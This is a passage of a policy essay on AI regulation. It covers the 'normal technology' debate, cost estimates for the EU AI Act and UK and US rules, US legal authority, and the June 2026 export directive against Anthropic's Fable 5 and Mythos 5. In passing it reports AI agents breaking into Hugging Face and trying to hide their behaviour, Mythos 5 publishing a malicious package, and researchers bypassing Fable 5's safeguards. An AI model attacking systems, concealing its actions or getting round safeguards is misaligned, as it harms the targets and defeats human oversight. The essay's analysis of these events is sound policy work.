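Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to basing policy on extinction probabilities, set out a different approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control, and they apply the word to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

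A model's capabilities are different from its effects. In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into products and the spread of those products. There is a "big gap between models and products", so high test scores don't mean that anyone will find a model useful. Similarly, a model can't do much damage until somebody puts it in a position to act.

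They also expect AI to spread slowly. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI is similar, companies and governments will have years to find problems and adapt, particularly in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous and rules are already strict.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restrictions on developing AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email filter can distinguish them better because it can check who sent the message and what it links to. Restrictions on development work only as long as everybody capable of building a dangerous model obeys them, and they concentrate the technology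 in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect more evidence, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't prove AI is normal, because its effects could be slow at first and sudden later. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting development does not extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. Their case is therefore no objection to California's chatbot law.

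They have since clarified their view twice. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They added that their view doesn't depend on models ceasing to improve, so readers who adopted it because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) addressed that summer's break-ins in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that AI safety researchers had largely seen the break-ins as a crisis of alignment, and proposed a middle ground between that view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

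### How the argument fares against the 2026 incidents

Ordinary precautions worked against advanced models in these incidents, which supports the distinction between capability and harm. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company detected and contained them. The Python software registry's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. According to Liu, a security executive told the Senate hearing that an attacker had used AI to try thousands of passwords on the network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

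These defences did not always work. Two of the victims Anthropic described had noticed nothing, and the executive warned that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks. A resilience policy has to pay for those defences, and its effectiveness is limited by the organisations that neglect them.

Hugging Face's experience also supports the worry that restrictions can hurt defenders. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to emphasise this, but it also said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

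The argument that slow adoption gives people time to learn from mistakes is weaker. OpenAI's agents caused a breach before one of the models involved had become a product, so there was no period of gradual adoption to learn from. A developer can run 10,000 copies of a new model on the day it finishes training, and hackers don't have to wait for a regulator or a purchasing department. Adoption may be slow in hospitals and factories, which would limit the damage AI could do there, but it offers little protection against a model that reaches other people's computers from inside a laboratory.

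### A first event too large to learn from

A disaster with no smaller precursor is the hardest case for resilience. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots". OpenAI used the same phrase about the Hugging Face breach. The hope is that people will learn from small failures in time to prevent a large one.

Suppose a flaw in AI systems will cause ten small incidents and one catastrophe, in random order, and that people will fix it after the first incident they hear about. The chance that the catastrophe comes before any warning is one in 11. If companies keep five of the small incidents secret and leave the flaw in place, the chance rises to one in six. Disclosure is valuable on these assumptions, but even full disclosure leaves a risk that few people would accept if the catastrophe were a pandemic.

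The assumptions are reasonable for cyberattacks, which range from small to large. They are much less reasonable for biological weapons, because a failed attempt to make a virus may leave no trace, and the first virus made successfully could spread around the world. Models that hide their behaviour would also produce fewer warnings, and OpenAI's agents had already tried to hide their behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience includes preparation as well as learning. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, look for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines before anything happens. These measures would also help in a natural epidemic, which is a good reason to adopt them whatever one thinks of AI. But none of them guarantees that the first attack will be small enough to recover from, so there is still a case for restricting the particular capabilities that could cause one. Incident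 records will be of little use in deciding how strict those restrictions should be, because officials would see no AI-assisted epidemics in them whether the danger was negligible or the first attack was a year away.

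## Estimates of what regulation costs

How strict a safety rule should be depends partly on its cost. Governments usually estimate that cost in a regulatory impact assessment, in which officials compare the costs and benefits of a proposal with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing.

A complete assessment would cover several kinds of cost. Companies spend staff time learning the rules, keeping records and proving that they comply. Governments pay inspectors. Customers may face higher prices, and they lose the use of products that companies delay or abandon. Officials have to weigh these costs against the harm the rule would prevent.

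Officials can estimate the cost of staff time by listing the tasks, estimating the hours for each and multiplying by a wage. Benefits are harder to value because officials would need to know how much harm would happen without the rule and how much of it the rule would prevent, which are subject to the same uncertainty about capabilities and harms. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the European Commission's assessments, reproduced the table of benefits from a draft assessment of the AI Act. The table lists the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable".

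Officials often leave a rule's benefits and the innovation lost to it out of their estimates, so the totals they publish mostly measure the cost of complying. Leaving out benefits makes the rule look worse than it is, while leaving out lost innovation makes it look better. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns that an analysis limited to compliance costs misses any extra burden on small companies, higher prices, changes in public trust and the effect of banning some systems.

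### The European Commission's estimate for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the original proposal for the AI Act. It mainly concerned high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Officials estimated the cost to suppliers in five steps:

1. They priced the hours an average company would need to meet the requirements on data, documentation and information for users. This came to about €10,800 for each AI system.
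2. They assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000.
3. They assumed that an average system cost €170,000 to develop, and put the burden at roughly 4 to 5 per cent of that.
4. They applied this percentage to a high forecast of European investment in AI in 2025, €65 billion. The result was about €3 billion if every system had to comply.
5. They assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million.

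Checks by outside bodies would add about €100 million. The totals exclude human oversight, which officials expected to cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

The fifth step matters most and had the least evidence behind it, because legislators had not yet decided which uses would count as high-risk. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the Commission's supporting study called the proportion of high-risk AI systems unknown. In a 2022 survey by the German institute appliedAI, about a third of AI start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk, though worried companies may have been more likely to reply. Using that share, the Commission's method gives a cost of €1 billion, twice the Commission's highest estimate.

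Critics produced much larger estimates. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), by Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, estimated the costs to businesses and consumers at €31 billion over five years. That averages about €6 billion a year, roughly ten times the Commission's highest figure for a single year, even when the cost of outside checks is added to the Commission's figure.

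One reason for the gap is the quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping a product up to standard. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that such a system costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Mueller included this cost. Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI already had such a system, and said that counting it would be "misleading". Leaving it out is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but a start-up whose only product cost €170,000 to develop might have to spend more on the quality system than on the product, which an average across companies does not show.

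The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the Commission's first draft, partly because it left unclear whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board approved the second draft but complained that it still did not clearly justify its cost figures or give their sources. The published version names its method and its main source, a supporting study. British officials later cited that study when they put the AI Act's cost in 2025 at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion.

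### The rules that came after the assessment

None of the options the Commission compared in 2021 was designed for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators added the rules for such models, including the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, during the negotiations that followed.

Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, appears to have published an estimate of what these rules would cost. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, the two bodies assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate.

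The 2021 figures can't supply the missing estimate. They describe a €170,000 product, whereas Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run at the European threshold costs about $7 million. The duties also differ, since testing a model for systemic risk has little in common with documenting a recruitment tool. Complying with the duties for these models may well cost a tiny share of a large developer's budget, but that is a guess. The European Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

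### The British comparison

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI regulation with the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). Officials compared three options with doing nothing. The sums below are ten-year totals, with later years discounted.

| Option | Costs | Benefits with a price | Reduction in harm |
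|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | £203 million | £36 million | Low |
| Existing regulators must consider the principles (preferred) | £387 million | £36 million | Medium |
| A new AI regulator enforces rules like the EU's | £7,567 million | £57 million | High |

Doing nothing would be the best choice if only the priced benefits counted. The preferred option costs £184 million more than the voluntary one and has the same priced benefits, so the case for it depends entirely on unpriced benefits. Those would have to be worth at least £351 million over the ten years, by the break-even method.

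Officials put a monetary value on only one benefit, the extra profit AI companies would make from greater public trust. After consulting experts, they assumed that the preferred option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They multiplied this by a coefficient from research on online shopping, among other factors, and got £2.7 million of extra profit from consumer spending in 2023. They acknowledged that they had no data for some of the inputs. They valued this minor benefit because they could find a formula for it, but rated the main purpose of the policy only as "Low", "Medium" or "High".

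The cost estimates also depend heavily on assumptions. Officials assumed that complying with the preferred option would cost each company a tenth as much as complying with EU-style rules. They also assumed that 10 per cent of businesses using AI would act on the preferred option, compared with 40 per cent under EU-style rules. These two assumptions alone make the total compliance cost for businesses using AI 40 times higher under EU-style rules, which the assessment estimates to be about 20 times as expensive overall. Lighter rules probably cost less, but the assessment doesn't provide independent evidence of how much less.

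The department acknowledged that the impacts "can not be accurately estimated at this stage" and that there was very little evidence on how well different kinds of AI regulation work.

### Five thousand hours of reporting

The US Commerce Department assessed a much simpler rule. In September 2024 it proposed permanent regulations for the reporting that Biden had ordered (Federal Register, 2024). A company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or a very large computing cluster, would have to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days.

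Officials estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. They thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". With 15 companies, the average is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year. The rule would be worth that cost if it reduced the annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten million.

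Officials did not explain how they arrived at 5,000 hours, and companies might need more. Even if they needed ten times as many, the cost would be very small for companies of this size. The estimate also leaves out the damage from a leak, a more serious omission because the reports would describe how each developer protects its most valuable models. The department recognised that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it. Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the rule could also burden open-source projects.

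This estimate does not indicate what it would cost to stop or delay a model, as the government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. If a new model would bring its users benefits worth $10 billion a year, delaying it by 30 days would cost them about $800 million, or 800 times the hypothetical cost of reporting. Delay is likely to be the largest cost of any rule that can hold up a release, and none of these three governments published an estimate of it for frontier models.

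### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

Without direct evidence on AI rules, critics often point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The economist Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues studied apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the United States and found that young European technology companies received less money, in fewer deals, after the law took effect.

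These studies are good evidence that a broad law can reduce entry by small companies. An app that earns €5,000 a year isn't worth keeping if compliance costs €10,000. The European Commission cites a survey in which 40 per cent of small and medium-sized companies spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year.

But the studies do not measure what people gained in privacy, so they can't show that the law did more harm than good. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been rarely used or may have handled personal data poorly.

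The findings on exit apply poorly to frontier AI, because a company that spends $70 million on a training run will not leave the market over a few hundred hours of reporting. Those findings are much more relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which affect many small suppliers. The findings on investment may apply a little better to large developers, because investors dislike legal uncertainty at any scale. A large developer might also release a model late in Europe, or not at all, if it can't tell what the law requires. That would harm Europeans, but counts of closed apps don't measure that harm.

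Some evidence suggests that regulators can also help companies raise money. The Commission cites a study of a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Financial companies that entered it raised 15 per cent more capital on average over the next two years. However, the regulator may have picked promising companies, and a sandbox supports companies as well as regulating them.

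### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, depending on when technical standards and other support became available, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). The final law delayed the duties by 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the original start date.

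The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the law on the grounds that delays to technical standards, and to the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance, had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had described the same delays in March.

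Legislators justified the delay by writing that they wanted to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". They didn't cite new evidence that the systems were less dangerous. Postponement is hard to reconcile with maintaining the level of protection, since people will go without the protection for another 12 or 16 months.

New evidence of harm did contribute to stricter rules elsewhere in the same law. Legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps when they banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse.

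The delay also reveals a weakness in the 2021 estimate, because the Commission had expected standards to guide companies and reduce their costs. A company without a standard has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what the law requires, and may have to redo the work later.

The European Commission's estimate of savings from its digital package covers only administrative costs, which are not enough to judge either a rule or its repeal. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says the whole package, including the AI changes, could save businesses up to €5 billion in these costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings.

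Stan (2026) writes in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thought the EU was deregulating too slowly, while digital-rights groups thought it had gone too far. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time, because the demands on high-risk systems were still excessive.

The postponement is weak evidence about the cost of frontier AI rules, because the new law left in force the duties that had applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

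### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Many critics argue that safety rules entrench large companies, because a fixed cost is a bigger burden on a small business. By the European Commission's figures, a compliance cost of €6,500 is 3.7 per cent of the value an average small or medium-sized company adds in a year (about €174,000), but less than 0.01 per cent of the value an average large company adds (€71.6 million). The Commission replied that most of the costs recur with every new product, so large companies can't spread them as widely as critics suppose. It also expected small companies to gain more from public trust and from having one set of rules across Europe. It concluded that the requirements would not create a barrier to entry, but admitted that they might discourage some small companies at the margin.

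The GDPR provides some direct evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' outside technology suppliers, such as those used for advertising. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors and were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

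Defenders of frontier AI rules reply that thresholds exempt small companies. In the American proposal, the Commerce Department expected to cover no small businesses, and the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But the AI Act's high-risk rules do cover small companies. The Commission refused to exempt them because a small company's software can affect millions of people.

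However, exempting small companies from paperwork doesn't guarantee fair competition. A start-up with rich investors could cross a compute threshold long before it had much revenue, and would then have far fewer staff than its rivals to handle compliance. Rules can also hurt small companies that are exempt from them. If a government restricted the release of powerful open models, a start-up that builds its products on them might have to buy access from a large developer.

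Light rules can favour large companies too. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that where foreign technology companies already dominate a market, loosening the rules may entrench them further. Nobody appears to have compared AI developers' market shares before and after a frontier safety law, and the laws are too new for a comparison to show much. The entrenchment argument is therefore strongest against broad rules with high fixed costs and approval schemes that newcomers would struggle to get through, and weak against a reporting duty that takes 15 rich companies a few hundred hours each.

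## Legal authority and the proof that courts require

When a company challenges a safety rule in court, judges may have to decide separately whether the government had the power to make the rule and whether officials had enough evidence to use that power. A restaurant inspector, for example, has the power to close a kitchen but must first find something wrong with it. She may have no power to act on rats she sees in a private house, even though they are evidence of a problem.

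Questions about the government's legal authority to regulate AI come up often in the United States because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI and presidents have relied on laws written for other purposes.

### A wartime supply law

Biden based his 2023 reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three active parts:

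- Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets him pay for extra production through loans, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

Biden used a power in Title VII that lets the president require reports from anyone, and inspect their records, as he thinks "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The president may use this power to study whether American industry can support national defence.

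The Commerce Department relied on that addition in January 2024, when it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing the models in question or planning to. When it proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register that September, it said that manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, missile launchers, radar and cybersecurity software. It also said that officials needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also describes Title VII as a power to survey industry for vulnerabilities.

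*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that Biden used the Defense Production Act too broadly when he required AI companies to report to the government. Presidents had mostly used the Act to secure physical goods, from minerals in the 1950s to ventilators in the pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. The president may collect information only to carry out the Act's purposes, and Mehra thinks the companies' reports would mainly have helped officials write future regulations. Biden had also justified his order partly by citing discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with defence.

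The point about shortages is weak, because a government surveys an industry partly to find out whether it can supply what the military needs. Biden also tied the reporting clause itself to the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure, rather than to discrimination or jobs.

Mehra's objection is stronger against the demand for test results on biological weapons. A model that might help a terrorist make a virus isn't obviously a problem of defence supply. Commerce replied that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who use AI to develop weapons, but by that reasoning the government could demand safety tests from the maker of almost any dangerous product. An industrial survey is a much better fit for questions about who owned the models, how companies guarded them and where the large computing clusters were.

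Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive make decisions of vast economic or political significance. Commerce expected its rule to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, so it is hard to argue that the rule has vast economic significance. The doctrine would be a much stronger argument against a ban on releasing models.

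Even Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security weaknesses to counter foreign enemies. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court deferred to the president's security reasons for restricting entry to the United States, and Mehra expects courts to show similar deference to such a disclosure rule. Much of the dispute is therefore about why the government wanted the reports. Commerce's 2024 explanation came closer to the justification Mehra asks for than Biden's order did.

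Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains more generally that presidents of both parties have turned the law into an all-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

Biden's use of the Act may also have helped a later administration with very different aims. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The company wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting power that Republicans had called "overreach". After Biden's order, it was harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

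### How much proof American courts require

Suppose Congress clearly gives an agency power over dangerous AI models, so that only the proof is in dispute. The agency bans companies from publishing the weights of any model that beats specialists on virology tests. Its evidence is roughly what was public in early 2026. Models were beating virologists on written tests, but the eight-week laboratory trial had found no significant benefit for novices and was too small to settle the question.

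The agency would want a court to follow *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, although nobody had proved that lead from exhaust fumes, rather than from paint or food, was making people ill. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. A federal appeals court held, by five votes to four, that endangering people means putting them at risk, so the EPA didn't have to prove that lead had already harmed anyone. Officials could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and theoretical projections, but not from hunches. The judges also considered probability and severity together, so a smaller chance of harm is enough when the harm would be worse.

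The virology ban would probably survive this test, because the agency can cite rising test scores and an imperfect trial as evidence, and the possible harm is enormous. But the judges in *Ethyl* were interpreting the words "will endanger", and a court today might read similar words more narrowly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

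Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court demanded stronger proof of risk in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million in workplace air to one. The agency had good evidence of harm at much higher concentrations and assumed that no level was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said the agency first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk.

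Stevens didn't require certainty or a precise figure. As examples, he said that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

Suppose the agency estimates that publishing these models creates a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million Americans. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year among about 340 million people, or an annual risk of about three in a million for each person. Over 45 years, roughly a working life, each person's risk is about one in 7,500. This lies between Stevens's two examples, so the agency could reasonably call it significant.

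The 0.1 per cent figure would be much harder to defend. No trial or record of past attacks supports it, so the virology ban would probably fail. But Congress could change that result, because Stevens was interpreting a workplace safety law. If Congress passed an AI law allowing action against a model that "may endanger" the public, the same evidence might be enough.

Whatever standard Congress sets, agencies have to explain their decisions. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers had planned to use automatic belts in nearly all of them, and officials said they could no longer be sure of the benefits because drivers could detach the belts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was unlawful, partly because the agency hadn't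 considered requiring airbags alone. The justices added that an agency can't justify a decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" and must explain how its evidence supports its choice.

To justify the virology ban, the agency would have to discuss the disappointing laboratory trial as well as the alarming test scores. It would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as making developers remove dangerous virology data before training, wasn't enough. If the agency repealed the ban under a later administration, it would have to give reasons for that too, because *State Farm* was a case about deregulation.

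Presidents are exempt from this duty because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law this kind of review depends on. Trump could therefore revoke Biden's AI order without giving a reason related to AI.

Courts are more willing to accept a prediction when it concerns national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The government feared that China would use TikTok to collect data on its 170 million American users. The justices accepted this prediction as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China hadn't yet used the app that way. They assumed that the law burdened free speech but still gave weight to the government's judgement.

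A company could argue that publishing model weights is speech. If Congress itself had passed the virology ban, on the grounds that hostile states might download the models, the government could cite *TikTok* in reply. The case would be less useful to an agency acting alone, because the justices were reviewing a law passed by Congress and stressed that their decision was narrow. They also did not rely on the classified evidence that the government had submitted, so the decision gives little support to officials who want to block a model because of secret tests.

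### Precaution in European law

The EU's treaties make precaution a legal principle, so European judges have had to decide how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. In 1998 EU governments banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because they feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, which made one of the drugs, challenged the ban. An EU scientific committee had found that Pfizer's drug posed no immediate risk to public health.

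In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The court held that officials could act without conclusive proof, but they couldn't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or insist on zero risk. They needed support from the scientific data available at the time and had to assess the risk as thoroughly as they could. They could reject the committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

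The virology ban would probably meet this standard of evidence if the agency published a proper assessment, because test results and a trial are more than conjecture. The judges would also ask whether the ban went further than necessary. A ban based only on a scenario, such as those the British government wrote about AI in 2030, would probably fail. A rule against models that escape human control might have failed for the same reason in 2023. It would be easier to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, although the break-in did limited harm.

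### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the public and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer protections and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops competing models.

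At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Commerce gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

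Two weeks later, in a letter dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Rasser says public access to Fable returned that day, 18 days after the first letter, but Anthropic gave the date as 1 July.

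### What each side claimed about the danger

The government published no evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of its case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that people could get past Fable's safeguards, and the result was serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused.

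Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It also said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

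*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the controls ended, gave more detail. It disclosed that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement hadn't mentioned. But all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often.

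Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The comparison is good evidence that this demonstration added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. Anthropic thinks the method unlocked only low-risk tasks that Fable refused as an extra precaution. Officials had to decide within a day or so, before anyone had done most of this testing.

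Both sides could have been right about the facts and still disagreed about what to do. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for controlling a model. A government can act because the model adds to what an adversary could already do, which is its marginal risk, or simply because the model has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison is a strong answer on marginal risk but almost irrelevant if capability alone is enough.

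Hoefer takes the capability approach seriously because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. It's also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so officials could use this approach to restrict almost any of them. Anthropic made a similar point when it warned that the government's standard would halt all new frontier releases.

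Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for judging such failures. Their draft would score four things:

- how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

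Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on existing tools. A shared scale would make future arguments easier to settle, but companies that want to keep selling their models have a reason to set a high threshold for intervention, so officials would need to test the scores themselves.

Other possible motives made the government's case harder to judge. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. One report, based on a single source, gave a different security reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told reporters that officials had never raised this. Without a written explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether the directive was a response to Amazon's finding, the reported access by the China-linked group or the earlier dispute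 over military use.

Under *State Farm*, a letter with no specific reasons would have been hard to defend. But Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, so a company generally can't challenge one as poorly reasoned and has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The legal dispute over the June directive was therefore mostly about whether officials had the power to issue it, even though the public debate was about whether they had proof to justify it.

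### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The government can send one without first giving public notice or inviting comments. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

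Under U.S. export law, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Model weights fit this rule fairly well, because someone who has them can run the model. The Commerce Department therefore had a plausible claim to authority over foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

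Ordinary customers are a different matter. They send a question to Anthropic's servers and receive an answer, without ever seeing the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this counts as a release of technology:

- In 2016 Commerce wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology.
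- Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

The exclusion of object code weakens what may be Commerce's best reply, that access to a model gradually gives away the technology. A foreign laboratory can use distillation to train its own model on another model's answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing so. But if the chance of reconstructing source code doesn't make the release of object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of copying a model should make access to it one.

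Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. This would justify restricting those answers, but Commerce restricted all foreign use of both models. To defend the broader restriction, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, the point on which the two sides disagreed.

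Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and its contents made the government's position look weaker. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it had restricted people of every foreign nationality and hadn't identified any such use. It had also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law fits better, but it doesn't settle whether a customer's use of a model is an export.

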